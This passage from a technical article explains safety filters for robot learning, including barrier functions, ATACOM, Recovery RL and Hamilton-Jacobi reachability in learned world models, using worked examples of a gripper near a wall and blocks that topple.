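where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. The theorem has two parts. If every state has some available input that satisfies the inequality, h is a valid barrier function. Any controller that always satisfies the inequality, and varies smoothly enough with the state, then keeps the robot in the set for ever.

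A safety filter based on this theorem picks the input closest to the base policy's proposal, among those that satisfy the inequality. Because the inequality is linear in u, finding that input is a *quadratic programme*, which a computer can solve many times a second.

Suppose a gripper is x metres from a wall and the controller can set the gripper's velocity v directly, with negative values meaning motion towards the wall. With h = x and α(h) = 2h, the rule becomes v ≥ −2x. If the policy commands the gripper to approach at 0.5 m/s from 0.1 m away, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s, the distance follows x(t) = 0.1e^(−2t), which halves about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero.

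Now add a drift of 0.05 m/s towards the wall that the model leaves out, perhaps because of a badly calibrated joint. The filter still orders v = −2x, but the gripper actually moves at

$$\dot x=-2x-0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t)=-0.025+0.125\,e^{-2t}$$

The gripper crosses the wall's position after about 0.8 seconds and settles 2.5 cm past it, where the filter's outward command of 0.05 m/s cancels the drift. If the wall is solid, the gripper presses against it instead.

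An engineer who knows that the drift never exceeds 0.05 m/s can change the rule to v ≥ −2x + 0.05, which keeps the gripper on the correct side of the wall. Raising the gain from 2 to 10 instead would reduce the error to 5 mm, but it would permit an approach five times as fast at the same distance. The gain also has an upper limit, because a real controller acts at intervals. At 50 decisions per second, a gain above 50 permits a speed that would carry the gripper through the wall before the next decision.

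The requirement that some available input satisfies the inequality is easy to overlook. At 1 m from the wall, the rule permits an approach at 2 m/s. If the motors can slow the gripper by only 1 m/s each second, it needs 2 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even though it obeyed the rule at the start. Guerrier and colleagues list the difficulty of designing a valid barrier function as a limitation of the approach. Researchers also learn barrier functions from data, sometimes in the latent space of a world model, and the proof then depends on the quality of the learned components.

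### Checking the way out first

Braking limits are easier to handle if the filter plans ahead. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes *predictive safety filters*, which use a model to modify proposed actions so that the robot stays within limits on its states and inputs. In the standard design, the filter searches for a short sequence of inputs that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, satisfies every constraint, and brings the robot to a small set of states where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. The robot executes the first input, and then the filter searches again.

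The guarantee follows from reusing the previous plan. After one step, the rest of that plan still respects the constraints, and the known controller can add one more step at the end. So if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. If the search for a new plan runs out of time, the robot can follow the previous one. The guarantee requires the final set, its controller, and either an accurate model or a bound on the model's errors with margins wide enough to absorb them.

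For the gripper, the final set can be the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. With braking of 1 m/s² and very short control steps, the filter permits any approach speed up to √(2x), the highest speed from which the gripper can stop in time. At 0.1 m from the wall, this limit is 0.45 m/s, more than double what the barrier rule allows. At 1 m, it is 1.4 m/s, while the barrier rule allows 2 m/s, which is too fast for the gripper to stop before hitting the wall.

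Prediction can also help a filter choose a better substitute for an unsafe action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out that shields commonly substitute a random safe action or a fixed fallback without considering how it affects the task. Their shield simulates safe futures and uses them to update the robot's estimates of how good each action is. In gridworlds, this improved performance and kept the hard safety guarantee.

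A moving person is much harder to model than a wall. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, use *fail-safe trajectories*, which need only a limit on how fast people can move. Before each short motion, the shield calculates all the space the arm could sweep during the motion and an emergency stop after it, and all the space the person could reach in the same time. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm may begin the motion. Otherwise, the arm carries out the emergency stop that the shield approved one step earlier.

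Suppose a person's hand can move at 2 m/s, each arm motion lasts 0.05 seconds and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop. The hand can travel 0.5 m in those 0.25 seconds, so the arm may move only if the hand is more than 0.5 m from everywhere the arm might sweep. By the same induction as before, the arm always stops before the person can reach it. The proof assumes that the arm starts from a safe standstill, that the person obeys the speed limit, and that sensing and braking errors stay within known bounds. The rule does not prevent someone from walking into a stationary arm, and an arm that shares a small table with a person may be stopped much of the time.

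### ATACOM: turning every action into a safe one

The filters above change a policy's action only when it fails a test. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) instead reshapes the whole action space so that any action the policy picks is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest theory of the method and reports tests on a physical arm.

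The method starts from constraints in the form k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state. For the gripper, k = −x. It then adds a *slack variable* μ ≥ 0 for each constraint, which measures the remaining room:

$$c(s,\mu)=k(s)+\mu=0,\qquad \dot\mu=\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$$

The first equation turns an inequality into an equality. The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy it form a smooth surface, the *constraint manifold*. For the gripper, this is the half-line μ = x. The robot satisfies the constraint as long as it stays on the surface with μ ≥ 0. The second equation gives the slack μ an artificial control input, u_μ. Because α(0) = 0 and u_μ is bounded, μ shrinks more slowly as it nears zero and does not reach zero in finite time.

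A point moving along a surface has a velocity tangent to it. ATACOM therefore computes the directions in which the robot and the slack can move together without changing c. These directions span the *tangent space*, and the policy's action a specifies how far to move along each one. The complete command is

$$\begin{bmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J_u^{\dagger}\psi\;-\;\lambda J_u^{\dagger}c\;+\;B_u\,a$$

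Here u_s is the command to the robot. The matrix J_u describes how the two inputs change c, and its pseudoinverse J_u† gives the smallest input that produces a desired change. The first term cancels ψ, the change in c that would happen with no input, such as when a person walks closer. The second term pulls the robot back to the surface if it has left. In the third term, the columns of B_u are the tangent directions.

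For the gripper, ψ and c are zero, and the command reduces to the policy's action times α/√(1 + α²). With α(μ) = 10μ, one of the simpler choices, the policy has almost full control at 1 m and very little at 1 cm:

| Distance from wall | Approach at 0.5 m/s: barrier filter | Approach at 0.5 m/s: ATACOM | Retreat at 0.5 m/s: ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 m | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
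| 0.01 m | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The safety theorem requires smooth constraint functions, at least one state that satisfies them all, and knowledge of how the robot responds to its inputs. Constraints at their limit must respond independently to the controls, so there cannot be more of them at once than the robot has control inputs. Finally, some command within the motors' limits must satisfy the equation. Under these conditions, a robot that starts on the surface stays on it, and one that starts close enough returns to it. The proof shows that the second term of the command keeps V = ½‖c‖², half the squared distance from satisfying the equality, from increasing.

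Liu and colleagues also prove what happens when the model is wrong by a limited amount. If a disturbance is never larger than ω and no constraint reacts to changes in the state by a factor of more than η, then

$$\dot V\ \le\ -\lambda\|c\|^2+\eta\,\omega\,\|c\|$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever ‖c‖ exceeds ηω/λ, so any larger error shrinks towards that value. For the gripper, η = 1, so with λ = 2 and a drift of 0.05 m/s the bound is 2.5 cm, the same error as in the barrier example. Bounded disturbances therefore limit the size of violations but do not prevent them.

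Barrier filters and ATACOM enforce closely related conditions. When no input satisfies the constraint, a barrier filter's optimisation has no solution. ATACOM still returns a least-squares compromise, but without a guarantee. On a simulated quadrotor, Liu and colleagues found ATACOM safer than barrier filters and less sensitive to disturbances. ATACOM also needs no optimisation at each step, but this saved only 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run.

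### Learning air hockey on a real arm

The main test is robot air hockey, in which a seven-joint KUKA arm must hit a puck into the opponent's goal. Twenty-one constraints keep the joints within their ranges, the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and the elbow and wrist clear of the table. All depend only on the arm's joint angles. The puck's behaviour is much harder to model, but it affects only the reward.

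In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM with wrong figures for the arm's top speed, ranging from 50% to 150% of the true one. Each setting had five training runs of 3 million steps. When the figure was too low, the arm generally broke fewer constraints but hit the puck more slowly. Overestimates led ATACOM to command speeds that the arm could not reach, and violations rose. Even with the correct figure, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to its 50 decisions per second and to errors in following commands. These violations do not contradict the theorem, which assumes continuous control.

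The physical experiment began with a policy that scored in 87% of simulated attempts but 12% of real ones. Training from scratch on the real arm would have taken more than 100 hours, so the researchers continued training this policy instead. They first ran 100 episodes to correct its estimates of future reward, then trained it for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. They tested the policy every 500 episodes with 100 shots from random positions.

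After the first 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start, but by the end it scored 71% of the time (95% interval about 61–79%), compared with 30% for an existing planning method. The planner hit harder, at an average of 1.23 m/s compared with 0.97 m/s, but the learned policy adapted to uneven airflow that pushed the puck sideways on one side of the table, which the planner did not allow for.

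The largest constraint violation in these tests was close to zero. This is strong evidence that an arm can learn a fast task on real hardware without damaging itself, though it comes from one training run. The researchers had no unprotected arm for comparison, so the experiment does not show how many violations ATACOM prevented. Hitting a puck also involves only a brief impact, not the sustained contact of insertion or polishing, although the researchers describe the task as contact-rich.

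### Letting the robot retreat

The last column of the gripper table shows a flaw in ATACOM. At 1 cm from the wall, ATACOM slows a retreat as much as an approach, so a robot that gets close to a limit tends to linger there. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with a variant called ATACOM-DC, which calculates whether each proposed action would raise or lower each constraint value and ignores the constraints that the action would relax. The gripper can then retreat at the full 0.5 m/s from any distance, but it still approaches as slowly as before.

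With a perfect model, ATACOM-DC keeps the original's guarantee, because it gives the robot more freedom only when the robot is moving away from a limit. In simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, with 15 training runs each, it learned faster than the original. Violations were generally similar or lower, except early in training. Magliano and colleagues note that faster motion on the KUKA arm may cause small violations, because the model does not include motor torques or the low-level controller. They have not yet tested ATACOM-DC on a physical arm.

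ATACOM also looks only one step ahead, so it can obey every constraint until the robot is trapped between two obstacles. Distributional ATACOM, which Günster and colleagues presented at the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, replaces the written constraint with a learned *feasibility value function*, an estimate of future constraint violation under the current policy. It learns a range of possible outcomes instead of an average and bases its decisions on the worst part of that range. It also adjusts its safety threshold during training to allow for errors in the estimate.

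A robot that learns its constraint must first collect experience, so its safety can't be guaranteed from the first step. In planar air hockey with a velocity-controlled arm, Magliano and colleagues got the best results by learning the immediate constraint instead of the long-term one, with a fixed threshold and no unprotected warm-up phase. Most of the safety gain came from removing the warm-up. They chose this setting because the arm can stop at once, which makes satisfying the immediate constraint sufficient, but it would not be sufficient for an arm with momentum.

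### What the proofs require

In the abstract of a talk at ECOOP 2026, a programming-languages conference, Könighofer calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding. The air hockey results suggest that the model can be quite limited if the constraints concern only the robot's own body, since manufacturers know an arm's geometry well. Constraints that involve other moving things require a more detailed model.

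Liu and colleagues measured this with a simple simulated robot that had to reach a target among ten circling obstacles. When the obstacles moved at up to half the robot's top speed, it succeeded in all 1,000 episodes if it knew their exact velocities. Its success rate fell to 93% when it estimated velocities from noisy positions, and to 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each step. With obstacles up to 50% faster than the robot, the three rates were 87%, 58% and 24%.

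The failures with exact velocities had a different cause. Fast obstacles can outrun the robot, and several obstacles moving at the robot's speed can close in at once and leave it no safe action. Better sensing does not help with either problem. The engineer has to define a smaller safe set that keeps the robot out of these situations. Liu and colleagues call the design of constraints that respect motor limits an open problem.

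Someone also has to write the constraint as a formula, and a neural network can supply part of it for complicated shapes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, trained a network to estimate the distance from any point to a person's body in a given posture. ATACOM then kept selected points on the robot at a minimum distance. In a physical demonstration, a two-armed TIAGo++ robot delivered a cup of water, keeping it upright while avoiding a person who reached across the table. The proof assumes the network's distances are exact, but the robot can cause a collision if the network overestimates them and is overcautious if it underestimates them.

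Perception errors have the same effect. If a camera places the wall 2 cm too far away, the gripper with the barrier filter can end up 2 cm past it, even with a perfect model of its own motion. Könighofer and colleagues note more generally that a shield can keep a robot out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Lifting the green block from between the two red ones makes nearly all of these requirements hard to meet. The constraint is easy to write, because a block's tilt is a single angle. But the robot can only infer that angle from camera images, and the effect of a push depends on friction, mass and the point of contact. When the gripper is not touching a block, its motion has no immediate effect on the block's tilt. This violates ATACOM's requirement that a constraint at its limit respond to the controls, and a block that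 is already tipping will continue to fall.

An engineer could instead forbid the gripper from coming within a centimetre of either red block. ATACOM or a barrier function could provably enforce that distance, as long as the robot knows where the blocks are. But the rule bans all contact with the red blocks, and if the gap is narrow, the arm might never reach the green block.

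## How is a safe set learned from data?

A shield for the block-lifting task would need a model of how a push tips a block, and nobody has one that is reliable enough. A safe set can instead be learned from recordings. But a recording shows only what followed the actions the robot took, whereas a state is safe if *some* available actions would avoid failure. To handle this gap, researchers have used three working definitions of a safe state: the robot has finished the task from there before, the estimated chance of a later failure is low, or the best available actions would still avoid failure. Only the third matches the meaning of "safe set" used so far, and the other two are substitutes that are easier to learn.

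### Returning to where the task succeeded before

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) presents a controller for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting point. Suppose the arm has lifted the green block once, slowly and without toppling anything. From every state along the way, there is a known sequence of actions that finishes the task without breaking a constraint. The states from all successful attempts form a *sampled safe set*, which is usually a small part of the true safe set. For example, an arm standing still far from the blocks is safe, but that state is outside the sampled set unless a successful attempt passed through it.

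On the next attempt, the controller uses a model to plan N steps ahead. The plan can take any route that respects the constraints, including a shortcut, as long as it ends on a recorded state from which an earlier attempt finished. The controller picks the plan with the lowest total cost, which is the cost of the N steps plus the lowest recorded cost of finishing from the end state. It executes the first action and plans again.

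The constraints hold at every step of every attempt, by the same induction as for predictive safety filters. Here the first plan can repeat the first N steps of an earlier successful attempt, and each later plan is extended with the action taken from its last state in an earlier attempt. Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the cost never rises from one attempt to the next.

The proof assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly, that every attempt starts from the same state, and that someone can supply a first successful attempt. That first attempt is often easy to supply. In Rosolia and Borrelli's example, a race car can drive its first lap very slowly.

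Requiring a plan to end exactly on a recorded state makes the planning problem hard to solve. For linear systems with disturbances, *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) proves that a robot can also stay within the *convex hull* of the recorded safe states, which contains all their weighted averages. The proof depends on linearity, and among obstacles an average of safe states can be unsafe. If one attempt lowers the gripper to the left of a red block and another to the right, the average position is inside the block.

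*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) replaces the known model with a learned one. Five neural networks each predict a range of possible next states. The width of each range represents randomness in the physics, and disagreement between the networks shows where data is scarce. A state counts as safe if it lies within a fixed distance of a state from a successful attempt.

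SAVED tests each candidate plan by simulating it several times in the learned model. It discards the plan if any simulation ends outside the safe set, or if more than a chosen share of simulations break a constraint. With 20 simulations and a required success probability of 90%, at most two simulations may break a constraint.

Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the earlier guarantees hold only when the dynamics are known and are either deterministic or linear with random disturbances. The induction breaks if the arm ends up somewhere the model did not predict, because the rest of the old plan may no longer work from there. A state close to a successful one may also be unsafe, since moving the gripper a centimetre can bring it into contact with a red block. SAVED also removes old states from the set, because the improved policy may no longer be able to complete the task from them.

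### Learning the set from images

SAVED used fewer than 17 numbers to describe the robot's state. Even a small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. The distance between two images is also a poor measure of how similar the situations are, because a moving shadow can change more pixels than a tilting block.

*LS³* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to images with a method called Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3). Its *encoder* compresses each image into 32 numbers, the *latent state*, and is trained together with a decoder that tries to reconstruct the image from those numbers. This training rewards accurate pixels rather than information about safety, so the latent state could omit a small but dangerous tilt.

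LS3 then trains several networks on latent states. One set of networks predicts how the latent state changes with each action. Others estimate whether a state has reached the goal, how long the rest of the task will take, and whether a constraint is broken. The safe-set classifier, f, estimates whether the robot can finish the task from a state. Its training target at step t is

$$\max\big(\mathbb{1}[s_t\ \text{belongs to a successful attempt}],\ \gamma_S\, f(s_{t+1})\big)$$

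The first term is 1 for states from successful attempts and 0 for all others. If the arm lowers its gripper perfectly but drops the green block at the end, the first term on its own gives every state in that attempt a target of 0, including the good ones at the beginning. The second term corrects this by using the next state's score. If the next state resembles states from successful attempts and scores 0.9, and γ_S is 0.9, the current state gets a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

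To choose an action, LS3 looks for a plan of H steps that satisfies two *chance constraints*, which are limits on probabilities under the learned model:

$$\Pr(z_{t+H}\in\text{latent safe set})\ \ge\ 1-\delta_S$$

$$\Pr(z_{t+i}\ \text{breaks a constraint})\ \le\ \delta_C\quad\text{for } i=0,\dots,H-1$$

Here z is the latent state. The first constraint keeps the robot able to return to familiar states, and the second limits the chance of a violation at each intermediate step of the plan. Wilcox and colleagues set this limit, δ_C, to 0.2 and used horizons of three or five steps. Because the limit applies to each step separately, the risks can add up. With a five-step horizon, four intermediate steps at 20% each could give a plan up to an 80% chance of violation. SAVED's limit applies to the plan as a whole.

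The planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, a search by repeated sampling. In the simulated tasks, it draws 1,000 random action sequences and simulates each one 20 times in latent space. It gives a large negative score to sequences that break either constraint, keeps the best 100, fits a distribution to them, and draws the next 1,000 from it. After five rounds, the robot executes the first action of the best plan and the search starts again.

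When no candidate plan ends in the safe set, LS3 multiplies the required classifier score, usually 0.8 at first, by 0.8 and searches again. The requirement falls to 0.64, then 0.51, and so on until a plan passes. This keeps the robot moving, but it relaxes the definition of safety in the situations its data covers least. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that continuous approximations of this kind give up the theoretical guarantees of the original controller. LS3 still strongly favors familiar situations, and tests on a surgical robot suggest that this is useful.

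### Estimating the chance of a later failure

Tying safety to past success rules out many harmless states. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed a method called SQRL that learns about failure directly. It trains a *risk critic* (they call it a safety critic), a network that estimates the discounted probability of failure if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

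$$Q(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here c(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In a failed state, Q is 1. In any other state, Q is γ times its average value at the next step, so if a failure is certain to happen n steps from now, Q = γⁿ. Training repeatedly adjusts the network so that the two sides of the equation match on recorded transitions, which gradually raises Q for earlier and earlier actions that led to a failure.

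SQRL blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, and the policy chooses among the rest. If the critic were exact and γ were 1, this would limit the probability of failure during an episode to ε, because the critic's estimate would include the risk of later actions. The probabilistic shields described earlier lack this property. In practice, the critic is learned and γ is below 1, so ε does not limit the real failure probability.

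The risk estimate depends on the policy the critic learns from. Early in training, the robot acts almost at random. A critic trained on that behaviour would assign a high risk to even a careful approach to the green block, because a random policy often knocks something over afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it was already blocking risky actions.

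The robot first trains where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation, and then learns a new task with the critic in place. In this second phase, SQRL also adds the estimated risk to the training objective using a Lagrange multiplier, a technique from constrained optimisation.

### Switching to a backup policy

Blocking an action does not help much if every alternative the policy is likely to suggest is also risky. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a similar critic but train two policies. The base policy pursues only the reward. The backup policy, which they call the recovery policy, tries only to reduce the estimated risk:

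$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{base}} & \text{if } Q(s_t,a_t^{\text{base}})\le\varepsilon\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The backup policy can be a network trained to choose low-risk actions, or a planner that simulates short action sequences in a learned model and picks the one with the lowest total risk. Because each policy has a single aim, neither has to trade reward against safety, and engineers can train both with standard algorithms.

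Switching to the backup policy can prevent the base policy from learning from its rejected proposals. Suppose the base policy proposes a quick lift, the critic rejects it, and the backup policy lowers the gripper instead. If this step is recorded as "lowered the gripper, no progress", the base policy learns something about lowering the gripper but nothing about its own proposal, so it may keep proposing the quick lift forever. Recovery RL therefore relabels the record as "proposed a quick lift, no progress". The base policy then learns that quick lifts make no progress in this state and tries something else. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block-lifting task.

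The critic and the backup policy train on the actions the robot executed, because they have to learn what those actions do. The base policy instead learns in an environment where the filter replaces its dangerous proposals with harmless actions. It may never learn that a quick lift topples blocks, so the filter, like a shield, has to stay on after training.

Thananjeyan and colleagues state that the switch works only if the critic is correct and the backup policy reduces the risk. They leave formal guarantees to future work. The modified world also changes whenever the critic or the backup policy does, so the base policy has to learn a task that does not stay fixed.

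### Asking whether failure can still be avoided

The risk critic estimates what will happen under a particular policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, an older method from control theory, asks what would happen if the robot did its best. It starts from a *margin* ℓ(s), which is negative in the failure set and positive elsewhere. For a red block, this could be the angle it can still tilt before it counts as toppled. The *reachability value* V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can:

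$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where f(s, a) is the next state. Suppose a tilted block has a margin of 0.4. If the gripper holds it, the block returns upright and the margin never falls below 0.4 again. If the gripper lets go, the block falls and the margin reaches −1. The maximum selects holding, so V is 0.4 and the state is safe. If the block would fall whatever the gripper did, V would be −1. States with negative V form exactly the unsafe set, and the action that leads to the highest next value gives the backup policy.

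The classical method calculates V on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method can also include an opponent that chooses the worst possible disturbance at every step, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Reinforcement learning could avoid the grid, but it cannot reliably solve this equation as it stands, because the equation has too many solutions. For a block that stands undisturbed forever with a margin of 1, the correct value is 1, but V = −5 also satisfies the equation, since the minimum of 1 and −5 is −5. If a network's initial estimate for this block were too low, it would still satisfy the equation, so training would not correct it.

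Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by adding a discount:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

For the undisturbed block, the only solution is now V = 1. More generally, the right-hand side becomes a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times its previous value. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this guarantees that standard learning methods converge to the one correct solution of the discounted equation. The guarantee applies to the idealised update, and a neural network trained on samples can still get the value wrong. Fisac and colleagues used the discounted form to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

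With discounting, the sign of V no longer marks the boundary of the safe set exactly. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step, so a failure in the distant future counts for less because the episode might end first. This boundary error disappears as γ approaches 1, but the contraction disappears too. The theory guarantees a tenfold reduction in convergence error after 22 full updates at γ = 0.9, but only after about 23,000 at γ = 0.9999.

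### Reachability inside a world model

For a camera-guided arm, neither f nor ℓ is known in advance. Nakamura and colleagues learn both and then solve the discounted equation in latent space. Their *world model* consists of an encoder and a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In the block simulation, the world model learns partly by reconstructing camera images. On the physical arm, a large pretrained vision network encodes the images, and they train only the prediction network.

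The margin ℓ comes from a classifier trained on images that someone has labelled as safe or failed, since it is much easier to label images of a spill than to write a formula for one. For a safe image, the loss is max(0, δ − ℓ), which is zero once the margin exceeds a small positive number δ. For a failed image, the loss is max(0, δ + ℓ), which is zero once the margin is below −δ.

The reachability value and the backup policy then train together on episodes generated by the world model. Each episode starts from the encoding of a real observation, because an arbitrary latent state might not correspond to anything in the world. In a preliminary test with a simulated car, the researchers stopped each episode after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. The world model can generate thousands of episodes in which blocks topple, so this training requires no contact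 with real blocks, and nobody has to demonstrate how to steady a tipping one.

While the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state from the base policy's proposed action and calculates that state's value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. In theory the threshold should be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the physical arm to allow for errors. The same filter can work with any base policy, including a human operator, but a new constraint requires a new value function.

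The researchers caution that even a perfect solution would ensure only that the robot does its best to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. Their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

### A block that will fall in 14 steps

In the block sequence described earlier, the arm hit the red blocks at step 14 and they had fallen by step 28. At impact, a filter has to detect a failure that is certain but still 14 steps away. If the margin is +1 while the blocks stand and −1 once one has toppled, the risk critic should output γ¹⁴ at impact. The reachability value V becomes (1 − γ) + γV with each step back from the fall, so at impact it is 1 − 2γ¹⁴.

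| Discount γ | Risk critic | Reachability value | Earliest warning before a certain fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | +0.79 | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | +0.54 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.74 | 68 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | −0.997 | 6,931 steps |

The last column assumes that the filter acts when the risk exceeds 0.5 or the reachability value drops below zero. Even if their networks had learned perfectly, both methods would miss the falling block with γ at 0.9, but they would catch it with γ at 0.99.

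The warning times match because the two methods are equivalent when the margin can only be +1 or −1 and the risk critic also assumes the safest available actions. In that case, V = 1 − 2Q in every state, and substituting this into the discounted reachability equation gives the risk critic's equation. So a reachability filter does not warn earlier just because its theory concerns unavoidable failure. Its advantages are that it assumes the best actions instead of the current policy's, and that it can use a graded margin, which shows how close a block is to toppling. Nakamura and colleagues squash their margin into the range from −1 to +1, which makes the two methods more similar.

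By the same relation, a reachability threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a risk threshold of 0.3. This is within the range of 0.25 to 0.35 that Recovery RL used on its simulated block-lifting tasks, so the methods were about equally cautious. But Nakamura and colleagues used a discount of 0.9999, while Recovery RL used 0.75 to 0.85 on those tasks. With a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, Recovery RL can detect an inevitable fall at most six steps ahead. This may be enough for its version of the task, which counts a tilt of only 15 degrees as a failure, so less time passes between the mistake and the failure label.

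Thananjeyan and colleagues chose low discounts because, when they raised γ too far, high risk estimates spread across the state space until the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. This can happen even when the critic is correct. For example, if a policy has a 1% chance of toppling a block at every step of a very long episode, the correct risk estimate is 0.05 at γ = 0.85 but 0.99 at γ = 0.9999. The policy will almost certainly topple a block eventually, but knowing this does not help choose the next action. A reachability value avoids this problem if some other policy would keep the blocks standing.

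Lowering the risk threshold works less well than raising the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.2 would catch the block that is 14 steps from falling, which has a risk of 0.23. But a 25% chance of toppling a block at the next step gives the same risk, so the filter could not tell whether a fall was certain or unlikely. The discounted reachability value has the same ambiguity when it averages over uncertain predictions, as it does in Nakamura and colleagues' equation.

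It is better to choose the discount factor γ based on the longest delay between a fatal action and the visible failure. With a risk threshold of 0.5, a 14-step delay requires γ to be at least 0.952. If the controller makes decisions twice as often, the same fall takes 28 steps and γ must be at least 0.976. An engineer who copies γ from another robot without checking that robot's control rate may therefore get half the expected warning time.

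Two papers from 2026 change the discount. One, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each future margin by the discount before taking the worst one, which shrinks distant margins without changing their sign. For the doomed block at γ = 0.9, the value is −0.9¹⁴ = −0.23, which is correctly negative, but a block that stays up for ever has a value of 0 because its discounted margin shrinks towards zero. A low discount therefore still makes the sign hard to learn, because a network must tell −0.23 from 0, or −0.005 from 0 for a fall 50 steps away.

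Chen and colleagues keep training stable in another way. Their method takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, and only sometimes includes the network's estimate of what comes afterwards. One parameter controls the horizon and another ensures the contraction, so engineers can lengthen the horizon without making training unstable. Chen and colleagues developed the method for humanoid robots. It evaluates a fixed policy instead of searching for the safest actions.

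### Failures on purpose

Learning model predictive control needs only one successful attempt, because its model and constraints are already known. SAVED needs a modest number of successful demonstrations, which can be slow or clumsy, and a function that checks whether a state violates a constraint. Neither method requires deliberate constraint violations.

Methods that must recognise or predict failures from data need examples of them. SQRL gets these from its practice phase, which can be costly if no good simulator exists. The other methods start with recordings:

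| Method and task | Recorded data | Failures in the data |
|---|---|---|
| LS3, simulated block pushing | 500 successful demonstrations and 300 other attempts | The 300 attempts mix random motion with deliberate violations |
| LS3, physical cable routing | 420 successful demonstrations and 150 random attempts | No separate set of deliberate violations |
| Recovery RL, simulated block lifting | 20,000 transitions | 363 transitions contain a violation |
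| Recovery RL, physical obstacle avoidance | 6,000 transitions | 649 transitions contain a violation |
| Latent safety filter, physical bag of sweets | 1,300 attempts, of which 1,000 used random actions | 150 deliberate spills |

To collect data for Recovery RL's block task, an automatic controller steered the gripper towards the target and added random noise once it was close, which made toppling likely. These recordings don't have to show the task succeeding, so engineers could reuse failures from other tasks in the same workspace. But the researchers also gave the base policy 1,000 transitions of successful lifting to help it explore.

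To label the bag-of-sweets recordings, Nakamura and colleagues only had to mark the first frame in which sweets had spilled, since every later frame was also a failure. One person labelled all 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours, or about seven seconds each.

The data must also show the actions that prevent failures. In the car test, Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on recordings without right turns. The resulting filter classified a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The same error could occur with a robot arm if its training data never showed a gripper steadying a tipping block. The filter would then interrupt lifts that were still safe.

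## What guarantee can a learned safe set carry?

A latent safety filter relies on a learned world model and a learned failure classifier, so even a perfectly calculated safe set would be valid only for that model and classifier. Nakamura and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy by testing their filter on a problem simple enough to have a known answer.

In this test, a simulated Dubins car drives at a constant 1 m/s, can only go straight or turn, and must avoid a round obstacle. Three numbers describe its state, so a grid method can calculate the true safe set. One filter used camera images, the car's heading and a world model trained on 2,000 random drives, while the other used the true state and dynamics. The same learning algorithm produced both filters, so any loss of accuracy comes from the world model.

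| | Filter using images | Filter using true state |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Unsafe states classed as safe | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Safe states classed as unsafe | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Starts kept safe, out of 250 | 240 | 246 |

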